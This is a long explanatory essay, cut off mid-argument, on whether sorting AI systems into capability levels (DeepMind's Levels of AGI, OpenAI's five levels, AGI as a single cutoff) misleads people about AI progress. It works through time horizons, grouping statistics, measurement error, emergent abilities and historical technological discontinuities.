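# Whether Capability Levels Distort How People See AI Progress

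## What capability levels are and what counts as distortion

Capability levels are a small set of ordered, named classes used to sort AI systems, much as schools sort exam marks into grades. Researchers at Google DeepMind published one such scheme, "Levels of AGI", in 2023, and OpenAI drew up another in 2024. Both are meant to track progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, although definitions differ. But many measures of what AI systems can do rise gradually. The question is whether sorting gradual change into a few classes leads people to misjudge how far AI has come and how fast it is moving.

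A statement that AI has "reached level 3" means different things under different schemes. On DeepMind's scheme, a general system at level 3 does most cognitive tasks as well as the top tenth of skilled adults. On OpenAI's, a level 3 system can act on a user's behalf for several days. Even a listener who knows which scheme the speaker means does not learn whether the system was almost at level 3 last month or had only just reached level 2, or how far it is from level 4. The answers might affect how a civil servant drafts rules or which profession a student chooses.

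### The DeepMind levels

"Position: Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2024) classifies AI systems by performance (depth) and generality (breadth). Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. The scheme has six levels of performance, counting level zero, but only two of generality. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A cut point is the value at which a system passes from one level to the next.

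| Level | Cut point for performance | Narrow example | General example, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk (people doing the work) |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | none yet |
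| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold | none yet |

Older articles call level 4 "Virtuoso", its former name. The claim that AI had reached level 3 was already true of a spelling and grammar checker in 2023. The interesting claims are about the right-hand column.

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill being measured. For English writing, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English, so the 50th percentile is much harder to reach than the average of everyone alive.

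A general system earns a level only if it performs at that standard on most tasks. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of September 2023 were already Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated the chatbots Emerging AGI overall. They call the exact share of tasks that counts as "most" an open research question. At one point they write of passing the majority of a future benchmark, and a few lines later they say the share will probably be very high but below 100 percent, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. They also don't fix the list of tasks, and instead want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding.

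This matters more than it may seem to. Write *p* for a system's percentile on a given task, *c* for the cut point of some level, and *θ* for the share of tasks required. The system has reached the level if

share of tasks on which *p* ≥ *c* is at least *θ*.

If the tasks are ranked from the system's best to its worst, its rating depends only on the task a fraction *θ* of the way down the list. Suppose a system takes ten tests and scores at the 99th, 97th, 95th, 93rd, 92nd, 91st, 70th, 60th, 45th and 20th percentiles of skilled adults. It is Expert if a level must be reached on six of the ten tests, Competent if on eight, and Emerging if on nine (assuming that the 45th percentile of skilled adults still beats an unskilled one). The published scheme does not settle which of these ratings is right. As a partial remedy, Morris and colleagues suggest that developers report the mix of performance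 levels in a model's documentation.

The authors proposed levels to give people a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, and to give policymakers clear criteria. They followed the example of the standard levels of driving automation, which they thought had made discussion of self-driving cars clearer. They intended each level to come with its own tests and list of risks. For instance, they expected job displacement to become a structural risk around Expert AGI, and the most extreme dangers to emerge at Exceptional and above. They proposed a second scale for how much independence people choose to give a system, which is separate from its capability.

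"Levels of AGI" also aimed to move away from treating AGI as a single endpoint. It reviewed nine definitions of AGI or similar concepts and found that several matched different levels on its scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGIs, which corresponds to the Emerging level. The definition that Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper, had helped popularise corresponds to Competent, and OpenAI's to Exceptional. People could then ask which level a system had reached, which is easier to answer than whether AGI had arrived.

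### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI showed its scale to employees in July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it. Axios, in *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*, listed the five levels: chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; agents, which take actions; innovators, which aid in invention; and organizations, which do the work of an organization. Quartz added that a reasoner solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no access to tools, and that an agent can act for "several days" on its user's behalf. OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at level 1 and "on the cusp" of level 2. PYMNTS noted that the scale was a work in progress and might change with feedback.

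No single quantity seems to increase from each of these levels to the next. Reasoners seem to differ from chatbots in the difficulty of the problems they can solve, and agents from reasoners in how long they can work unsupervised. Innovators add novelty, and organizations add scale and the coordination of many jobs. The levels describe different kinds of activity, and systems won't necessarily reach them in the listed order. A program that handles routine correspondence for a week without supervision is an agent in this sense, whether or not it could pass a doctoral examination.

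DeepMind defines its Competent and Expert levels by percentile, though the data may be hard to collect. OpenAI's levels aren't based on a common quantity, so "on the cusp" doesn't specify how far away a level is. Each level could have its own measure, such as working days for agents, but the published descriptions don't provide one. Axios suspected that AI companies were "transferring their hand-waving from one set of words to another".

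Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that the scale also omits AGI, which OpenAI exists to build. It is therefore unclear whether AGI is level 4, level 5, or a future level 6.

### AGI as a scheme with one cut point

The word "AGI" used alone is also a scheme of levels, with only two levels, AGI and not yet AGI. People draw the line between them in different places, so two people can agree about all of a system's test results and still disagree about whether it is AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and adds a graded score on which GPT-4 reached 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. On the DeepMind scale, OpenAI's definition is two levels above Legg's.

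This cut point once had financial consequences. As Goldman explained, OpenAI's board was to determine when the company had attained AGI, and any such system would fall outside Microsoft's licences. By September 2026 it no longer did. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report from the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither executive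 named a definition, a test or a threshold.

### Continuous measures

A continuous measure reports a capability as a number on a graded scale, so that a small improvement in the system appears as a small change in the number. The word "continuous" is slightly loose, since a test with 500 questions has only 501 possible scores. When a level summarises such a number, the number is the level's underlying measure.

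The main example in current use is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because scores on ordinary benchmarks say little about what a model can do in the real world. The researchers first timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks. They then ran each model on the same tasks, around eight times per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fitted a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

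P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*))),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *β* is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h* the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The same curve yields a shorter horizon for anyone who needs more reliability, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an 80 percent version beside the 50 percent one. The time in question is always the human's. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

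The 2025 paper estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A chart of time horizons can show every intermediate model, whether or not that part of the scale has a name.

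DeepMind's researchers would agree that capability is a matter of degree. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the levels paper, describes the levels framework as treating intelligence as "a continuous, multidimensional construct" and proposes plotting how a system performs on ten separate faculties. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), another essay from DeepMind, opens with a section on "the continuum of general intelligence". The levels deliberately simplify this continuum, but a scale with five cut points is still finer than the single yes-or-no question it was meant to replace.

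### What counts as distortion

A distortion is a gap between the change an audience perceives or predicts and the change in the underlying measure, or a worse decision that results from such a gap. Omitting detail is not enough, since every summary does that. Suppose a system goes from the 89th percentile to the 91st, and so from Competent to Expert. A reader who takes this for a modest improvement has lost some detail but has not been misled, while one who concludes that the system has become a different kind of thing has been misled, unless something else also changed at the 90th percentile.

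A false threshold is a cut point that people treat as a change in kind, although neither capabilities nor their effects change abruptly there. Effects are included because they can jump even when a system's score barely changes, for example if a small gain in reliability lets a company leave the system unsupervised. Some writers think AGI itself is a false threshold.

Critics can make four objections to levels. A system that barely passes a cutoff may seem to have improved a lot. Improvement within a level may go unnoticed because the label does not change. People may change a level's criterion after a system meets it, or because it did, which is known as moving the goalposts. Finally, forecasters' predictions may drift toward the next named level. The claimed benefit is that levels give policymakers and the public a few shared terms with defined criteria, which they can use to agree in advance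 on what to do.

Showing that people misunderstand AI progress when given levels is not enough to prove any of these charges, because people also misunderstand it when given a chart, a table of scores, or an adjective from the company selling the product (Brockman called Astra a "generational leap"). A fair test would describe the same systems and results to some people in levels and to others in one of these alternative forms, then ask both groups how much had changed and what they expected next. Levels distort, in the sense that matters for choosing between formats, if the first group does worse.

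The second group would also have problems. METR (2026) warned that the error bars on its time horizons had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10 or 20 percent above the previous best. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

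## What happens when a continuous measure is cut into levels

When a single quantity underlies a scheme, a system's level is a count of the cut points it has passed. Write *x* for the underlying measure and *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on for the cut points in rising order. Then

level(*x*) = the number of cut points *c*ₖ for which *x* ≥ *c*ₖ.

Cutting a continuous measure into levels produces what mathematicians call a step function, whose graph is flat between cut points and rises by one unit at each. The level doesn't show where a system lies between two cut points. It also introduces jumps that aren't in the original measure, because even a tiny improvement raises the level by a whole unit if it crosses a cut point.

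*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) describes levels as "equivalence classes", meaning groups whose members count as the same for some purpose. It pairs its levels with a continuous index that tracks changes within each level. Most schemes have no such index, so their users have only the levels to go by.

### A worked example with time horizons

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. Suppose a committee turned these horizons into levels, with cut points at 1, 8, 40 and 167 hours: an hour, a working day, a working week and a working month. (Nobody uses these cut points. They are here for the arithmetic.)

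If the horizon starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it is *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*). Solving for the dates at which it passes two neighbouring cut points, and subtracting one from the other, gives the time a system at the frontier spends in a level:

wait = *D* × log₂(*c*ₖ₊₁ / *c*ₖ).

The starting horizon cancels out, so the wait depends only on the doubling time and the ratio of the two cut points.

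| Level | Time horizon | Ratio of cut points | Wait if horizons double every 3.6 months | Wait if they double every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 hours | 8 | 10.8 months | 19.3 months |
| 2 | 8 to 40 hours | 5 | 8.4 months | 15.0 months |
| 3 | 40 to 167 hours | 4.2 | 7.4 months | 13.3 months |

The last column uses the slower pace that METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025. At the current pace, the best models would take about 27 months to go from a one-hour horizon to a horizon of one working month. Their horizon would double more than seven times at an even rate, but their level would change only three times. Models with 9-hour and 39-hour horizons are both at level 2, even though they are seven and a half months of progress apart. A model with a 41-hour horizon is at a different level from the 39-hour model, with only about eight days of progress between them.

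The waits also get shorter, from 10.8 months to 7.4, so someone who followed only the levels would conclude that progress was accelerating, even though the growth rate in the example is constant. The waits shorten because a working day has eight hours, a working week has five days, and a month has a little over four weeks. If the committee added a cut point at 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, the next wait would be 12.9 months and progress would seem to have slowed sharply. Equal waits require cut points that rise by a constant multiple, such as 1, 8, 64 and 512 hours, but 64 and 512 hours don't correspond to familiar units of work.

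Morris and colleagues warn that systems may not move through the levels at an even rate. They mean that progress itself may accelerate, for instance when a system gains the ability to learn new skills. But an observer who knows only the dates of the level changes can't tell a real acceleration from unevenly spaced cut points.

Moving a single cut point also changes when a level is reached. If the committee counts a working day as ten hours rather than eight, level 2 arrives about five weeks (3.6 × log₂(10/8) months) later. That delay could push an announcement into the next quarter or determine which of two companies reached the level first.

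All this treats progress as steady on a logarithmic scale of time horizon. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes a person. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Two levels can be equally wide on the logarithmic scale but very unequal in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, which rests on observed dates, so the waits in the table still hold.

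### How much information grouping loses

Statisticians studied grouping long before anyone graded AI systems. Cox (1957) asked how to condense a variable into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and gave numerical recommendations for a normal distribution (the bell curve). Eubank's *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation* connected this problem to approximating a curve with a series of flat steps.

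One way to measure the loss is to replace every value with the average of its group and see how much of the original variance is left. If a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is split at the median, the upper half averages √(2/π), about 0.80, and the lower half averages about −0.80. The variance of these averages is 2/π, the square of √(2/π), so a median split keeps about 64 percent of the variance. Each added group keeps more of the variance, but by a smaller amount than the one before. With cut points chosen to keep the most variance, three groups keep 81 percent, four keep 88 percent and five keep 92 percent. For five groups, those cut points lie about 0.38 and 1.24 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

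Psychologists have often used the crudest form of this practice, which is to cut a continuous measure into just two levels. In *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues examined the habit of dividing people into "high" and "low" groups at the median and comparing the groups' averages. If two variables are jointly normal, splitting one of them this way shrinks their correlation by about a fifth, to 0.80 of its original value. Squaring 0.80 gives 0.64, so a researcher who does this to simplify the analysis loses about 36% of the variance the two variables share.

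Dividing a continuous measure into five groups reduces it to a single digit and still keeps 92 percent of the variance, which is a reasonable argument for capability levels. But this figure holds only if the cut points are well placed and the systems being compared are spread across all five groups.

The systems that people most want to compare usually have similar scores. ARC-AGI-3, a test made by the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how few actions a system needs compared with people. ARC Prize lists 19 scored entries from July to November 2026, ranging from 0.17 to 100 percent. Dividing these scores into two levels at 80 percent keeps about 85 percent of their variance, well above the figure for a median split, because most of the scores are near the bottom or the top. But the six entries above the cut point, which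 come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all scored over 96 percent, and the level keeps none of the variance among them, so it can't help a buyer choose between those three companies.

The raw score doesn't help that buyer much either. On ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the series, ten entries tie at exactly 98.5 percent. But when many systems score near the top of a test, its makers can write a harder one. On ARC-AGI-2, the same six leaders range from 91.3 to 95.8 percent. Similarly, a scheme of levels can add cut points where the leading systems are. DeepMind's scheme had no divisions within Emerging AGI, so it couldn't show which chatbot of 2023 was best.

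If the systems occupy two levels instead of one, the result depends on where the cut point falls among them. Suppose their abilities are normally distributed and a share *p* of them lies above a cut point *c*. The share of variance that the two groups keep is

φ(*c*)² / (*p*(1 − *p*)),

where φ(*c*) is the height of the bell curve at *c*. With half the systems above the cut point, this is the familiar 64 percent. With a tenth of them above it, the figure is 34 percent, and with one in a hundred it is 7 percent. A level that only one company has reached is the most newsworthy kind, and by this measure it carries the least information about the field.

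### Percentile cut points and the "most tasks" rule

DeepMind's cut points are percentiles of skilled adults, and equal differences in percentile are not equal differences in skill. If skill is normally distributed, the cut points for Competent, Expert and Exceptional (the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles) lie 0, 1.28 and 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The gap between Competent and Expert is more than four times the gap between Expert and Exceptional in percentile points (40 against 9), but only about a quarter larger in standard deviations. Because most people are near the middle, a system can move from the 50th percentile to the 51st by improving 0.025 of a standard deviation, while moving from the 98th to the 99th takes eleven times as much improvement. A chart of percentiles over time would therefore show a steadily improving system rising quickly through the middle percentiles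 and slowly near the top.

The Superhuman level begins where performance is better than that of all humans, so this top cut point is further above the mean for a skill that many people practise than for a rare one. The best of a thousand people drawn from a normal distribution is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is 4.9 above it. Real skills may not follow a normal distribution, and a longer upper tail would stretch the higher levels further.

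These cut points are a mediocre way to group people. The three percentiles divide skilled adults into four groups that keep about 76 percent of the variance in skill, while three well-placed groups would keep 81 percent, mainly because half of all skilled adults fall in the bottom group. Morris and colleagues were not trying to preserve variance, and "better than nine in ten professionals" is easier to grasp than "1.24 standard deviations above the mean", but choosing cut points for clarity makes the levels uneven.

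The "most tasks" rule applies two cutoffs. The first marks each task as passed or failed, which can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. This is one proposed explanation for abilities that seem to emerge suddenly in larger models. The second cutoff applies to the share of tasks passed, and can make a small increase in that share look like a jump too. Such rules are common. For example, the AGI Society describes a test by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage with ten very different tasks, in which success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. A system that had passed seven tasks would need to pass only one more to provide strong evidence of generality.

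Under rules like this, a small improvement can change a system's level, especially when tasks resemble one another. For example, a benchmark might have 100 tasks and require the 90th percentile on 80 of them for Expert AGI. Suppose a system meets that standard on 74 tasks, and ten of the tasks it fails are variations on spreadsheet work, where it is at the 88th percentile. If an update raises it to the 91st percentile at spreadsheets, it passes 84 tasks and becomes an Expert AGI, though it has improved only slightly at one skill. A different update that raised it from the 91st percentile to the 98th on all 74 tasks it already passed would be a far larger improvement but would leave its level unchanged.

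Real benchmarks are clustered in this way. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families and that results within a family are correlated. METR's analysis gives large families less weight for this reason. To see how much clustering can matter, suppose a system's true pass rate on a 100-task benchmark is 80 percent. If the tasks were independent, the standard error of its measured pass rate would be 4 percentage points. If they came in 20 families of five, and the system always passed or failed a family as a whole, the benchmark would amount to 20 tasks and the standard error would be 9 points.

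Chojecki's scheme counts families of tasks instead of individual tasks, so ten spreadsheet tasks in the same family count once. A family is covered if the system's average quality in it meets a threshold, and generality depends on the share of families covered. But a system that just misses the threshold in several families still gets the same credit for them as one that can't do the work at all.

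On a living benchmark, the share of tasks a system passes can also change while the system stays the same. If a system passes 80 of 100 tasks and testers add ten that it fails, its share drops to 73 percent and it loses its level. The new tasks may well measure the system more accurately, but a reader who hears that it dropped a level would naturally assume it got worse.

### Misclassification near a cut point

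So far the underlying measure has been exact. Every real measurement has some error, and near a cut point a small error is enough to produce the wrong level. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the system's true value is a distance *d* from the nearest cut point, the chance that error carries the measurement across it is

Φ(−*d*/σ),

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. The chance is one half for a system right at the cut point, 16 percent at a distance of one standard deviation, and about 2 percent at two.

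On a test with 100 independent questions and a cut point at 80 correct answers, a model that would get 78 percent right in the long run has better than a one in three chance of passing. If its developer releases three versions of equal ability, and each takes a freshly drawn test, the chance that at least one passes is about three in four. News reports would then say that the company's latest model had reached the next level. The error in each score is about four points, the same as elsewhere on the scale, but near the cut point it determines whether the model is reported to have reached a new level.

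The errors in time horizons are much larger. In the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) notes that METR treats the human time for each task as precisely known, although testers estimated many of the times from a few attempts and no human succeeded at some tasks. If the human times were all off by as much as individual people differ from one another, the models' horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 20 hours could then be anything from 8.7 to 46 hours.

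In the invented scheme above, that uncertainty is wider than most of the levels. A measured horizon is safely inside a level only if it could be 2.3 times longer or shorter without crossing a cut point. A level can therefore contain safe horizons only if its upper cut point is at least 5.3 times its lower one. Level 2 spans a factor of 5 and level 3 a factor of 4.2, so neither contains any. In level 1, only horizons between 2.3 and 3.5 hours are safe.

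The doubling time is much more robust. It moved by less than 10 percent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the growth rate. The wait between levels is proportional to the doubling time, so it is well known, but the dates of the level changes are not. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizons moves every level change by 4.3 months. Accounting for failed human attempts, which raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent, is enough to bring the changes forward by five to nine weeks. A forecaster could correctly predict that two level changes will come eight months apart and still get both dates wrong by months.

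Individual models can be even harder to place. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes parts of levels 1, 2 and 3. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, so the central estimates put two models only two and a half months apart on opposite sides of the 8-hour cut point. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the benchmark had few very long tasks, the human times for those tasks were often guesses, and the model was close to the limit of what the test could measure. Reporting only "level 2" would hide this uncertainty, while "level 2, possibly 1 or 3" would show it but would hardly be simpler than the interval.

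More testing reduces random error, but it can't determine which test conditions are right. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model on the same test. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9 percent in a second set-up, which preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. If a level began at 80 percent, Astra would reach it in the second set-up but not in the first.

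Computing effort doesn't explain the difference. ARC Prize ran Astra at six reasoning settings, from none to maximum. Its standard scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, while its scores with preserved reasoning never fell below 96.7 percent. All six settings therefore fail in the standard set-up and pass when reasoning is preserved. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

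OpenAI had complained about the standard conditions in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The software also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games, up from 13.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it uses the same two settings in its own products.

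ARC Prize defends both set-ups because they measure different things. The standard one compares all companies' models through the same plain interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The other measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built. Anyone assigning levels would have to choose one set-up or give Astra two levels. Morris and colleagues had the same problem with the image generator DALL-E 2. They rated it Expert, but added that it might be only Competent in practice, because most people couldn't write prompts good enough to get its best results.

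A continuous score does not resolve the disagreement between Astra's two results, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, but it does let readers see how large it is. The AGI Society prints "62.7 / 99.9%", and ARC Prize now publishes both results with the conditions marked. If the scores are converted to a level, the effect depends on the cutoff. At 80 percent, Astra passes on one result and fails on the other. At 50 percent, it passes on both, and the level does not show the 37-point gap.

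The set-up also affects how big the advance from one model to the next appears. ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 percent in July and GPT-6 at 99.95 percent in September, but the first score comes from the plain set-up and the second from the one that preserves reasoning. In the plain set-up alone, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still an enormous change in two months. ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities", and that step was in the underlying measure rather than the result of a cut point.

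## Whether AI progress has real thresholds

A sudden change of capability level may be accurate rather than misleading if AI abilities arrive suddenly, or if a small gain in ability can abruptly change what AI does in the world. Researchers have debated since 2022 whether abilities arrive suddenly, mostly in language models that seemed to acquire skills all at once as they got larger.

### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

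In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that large language models had "emergent abilities", which appear only once a model's size or training computation passes some point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised coding tasks as examples. On such tasks, models up to a certain size did no better than random guessing and larger ones did much better, so the improvement could not be predicted from the small models' scores.

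A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came instead from how researchers scored the tests. Many tests give credit for an answer only if every part of it is right, so a model can improve steadily at each part while its score stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up.

Suppose a task has *n* steps, every step must be right, and the model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

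P(whole task right) = *p*ⁿ.

With 50 steps, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 95% |

On a task with 50 independent steps that must all succeed, raising the accuracy per step from 0.90 to 0.95 adds about 7 percentage points to the success rate. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99, a slightly smaller improvement, adds about 53. A short test makes the jump look even more sudden, because a model that solves 0.5 percent of problems will score zero on a 100-problem test about 60 percent of the time.

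Still, the formula has no discontinuity. The error rate per step has to halve more than four times for the success rate to rise from 10 to 90 percent. The rise looks sudden only if researchers test a few models that are far apart in ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on addition. When they switched to measures that give partial credit, larger models got steadily more digits right, with no sudden leap, according to Quanta Magazine. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that they found mostly smooth curves across several families of models but accepted that some genuine discontinuities might exist. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, applying a threshold to a smoothly rising score is enough to produce the jump, just as applying a cut point is in a scheme of levels.

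Partial credit isn't the right measure for every purpose. Someone adding up an invoice needs every digit to be correct, so a model that gets nearly all of them right is not much use. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that arithmetic skill grew gradually, but not whether its usefulness did. Still, anyone tracking the accuracy per digit could have foreseen the rise in fully correct answers.

Several later studies found jumps that partial credit did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models partway through training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. It scored them by accuracy and by two graded measures, the probability a model gave to the right answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth. All three measures improved markedly once the model's pre-training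 loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell below a certain value. If all-or-nothing scoring had caused the jump, the graded measures should have smoothed it out. The result is a real threshold of a sort, but it marks where improvement begins, and the score may rise gradually from there.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, rejected the claim that the jumps had disappeared and argued that they remained in some tasks, including modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock) and French-to-English translation. It also objected to the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to decide which results were emergent, so the dispute depended partly on where they had set the cutoff. Suppose four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The statistic divides the total gain, 85 points, by the median step between neighbouring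 models, 10 points. The result, 8.5, is too low to count as emergence, although most people would call the rise from 20 to 90 a jump.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) is the most persuasive of the replies because it compared models that differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes the accidental details of a training run. The researchers trained many models to do addition, and the results fell into two clusters, one good and one bad. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a graded score, the model's error on the worst single piece of each answer. Some models had learned the skill and others hadn't, with few in between. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* describes something similar within a single training run, where several graded measures of a small model's output, such as word length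 and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same moment.

So all-or-nothing scoring explains many of the reported jumps but not all of them. The remaining jumps may matter less for capability levels, because they mostly concern single skills, while a level such as Expert AGI covers a wide range. If a benchmark tested 200 skills, and models gained each one overnight but on a different date, no single gain would raise the overall score by more than half a percentage point. For a general level to change suddenly, models would have to gain many skills at once. The result on MMLU comes closest to this, since that exam covers 57 subjects, but the models may have learned a single skill, how to handle multiple-choice questions.

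Emergent abilities also tend to appear low on the scale, where a model first does better than guessing. DeepMind's cut points for Competent and above are much higher, and nothing in this literature suggests that a model changes abruptly at any of them.

### How often technologies jump

The research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in the history of technology to get a base rate for AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years of progress at the old rate arrived at once. In its example, a quantity stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

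The researchers collected 38 trends, including the span of bridges, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the height of buildings. They found jumps of at least ten years in 20 of the trends and jumps of at least a century in 15. Many of these jumps depended on poor data or on a debatable reading of the earlier trend. Only ten events produced a jump of at least a century that clearly broke with the past, affecting 12 of the trends (32 percent). Since the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, they treat such figures as a rough upper bound.

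*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a third of these might meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would lower the share from 24 to 8 percent.

Nuclear weapons, the best-known of the big jumps, represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. Neither of the two AI cases qualified even as a ten-year jump. These were AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that many people credit with starting the boom in neural networks, and the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The finding about AlexNet is rather weak, because AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

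The choice of trend line can create or remove a jump. When the researchers extrapolate the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships in the usual way, with straight lines or exponentials, they find eleven discontinuities of ten years or more. When they fit a hyperbola, which steepens faster than any exponential, they find none.

For AI, the larger problem is that AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, ten years of progress amounts to 33 doublings, or a ten-billion-fold increase. AI could pass through every level in every published scheme without a discontinuity by that definition. The historical record is a good reason to doubt that AGI will arrive in one unexpected jump, but it is weak evidence about whether a government will have time to react.

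It also contains several cases where the speed of progress changed permanently. Airspeed records rose by about 16 miles per hour a year until a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set a new record in 1956, and by 129 miles per hour a year afterwards. The doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43 soon after the invention of printing.

### Gradual in effort, fast in time

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) base DeepMind's safety plans on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities will make no large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. If this holds, a developer can test each new system, find which safety methods are starting to fail, and repair them before the next one. If it doesn't, and one step leads from a chatbot to a system that can do all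 human work, they expect that they would be unprepared for some major problem.

The assumption concerns inputs and not dates. Write *C* for capability and *I* for inputs. Then

d*C*/d*t* = (d*C*/d*I*) × (d*I*/d*t*).

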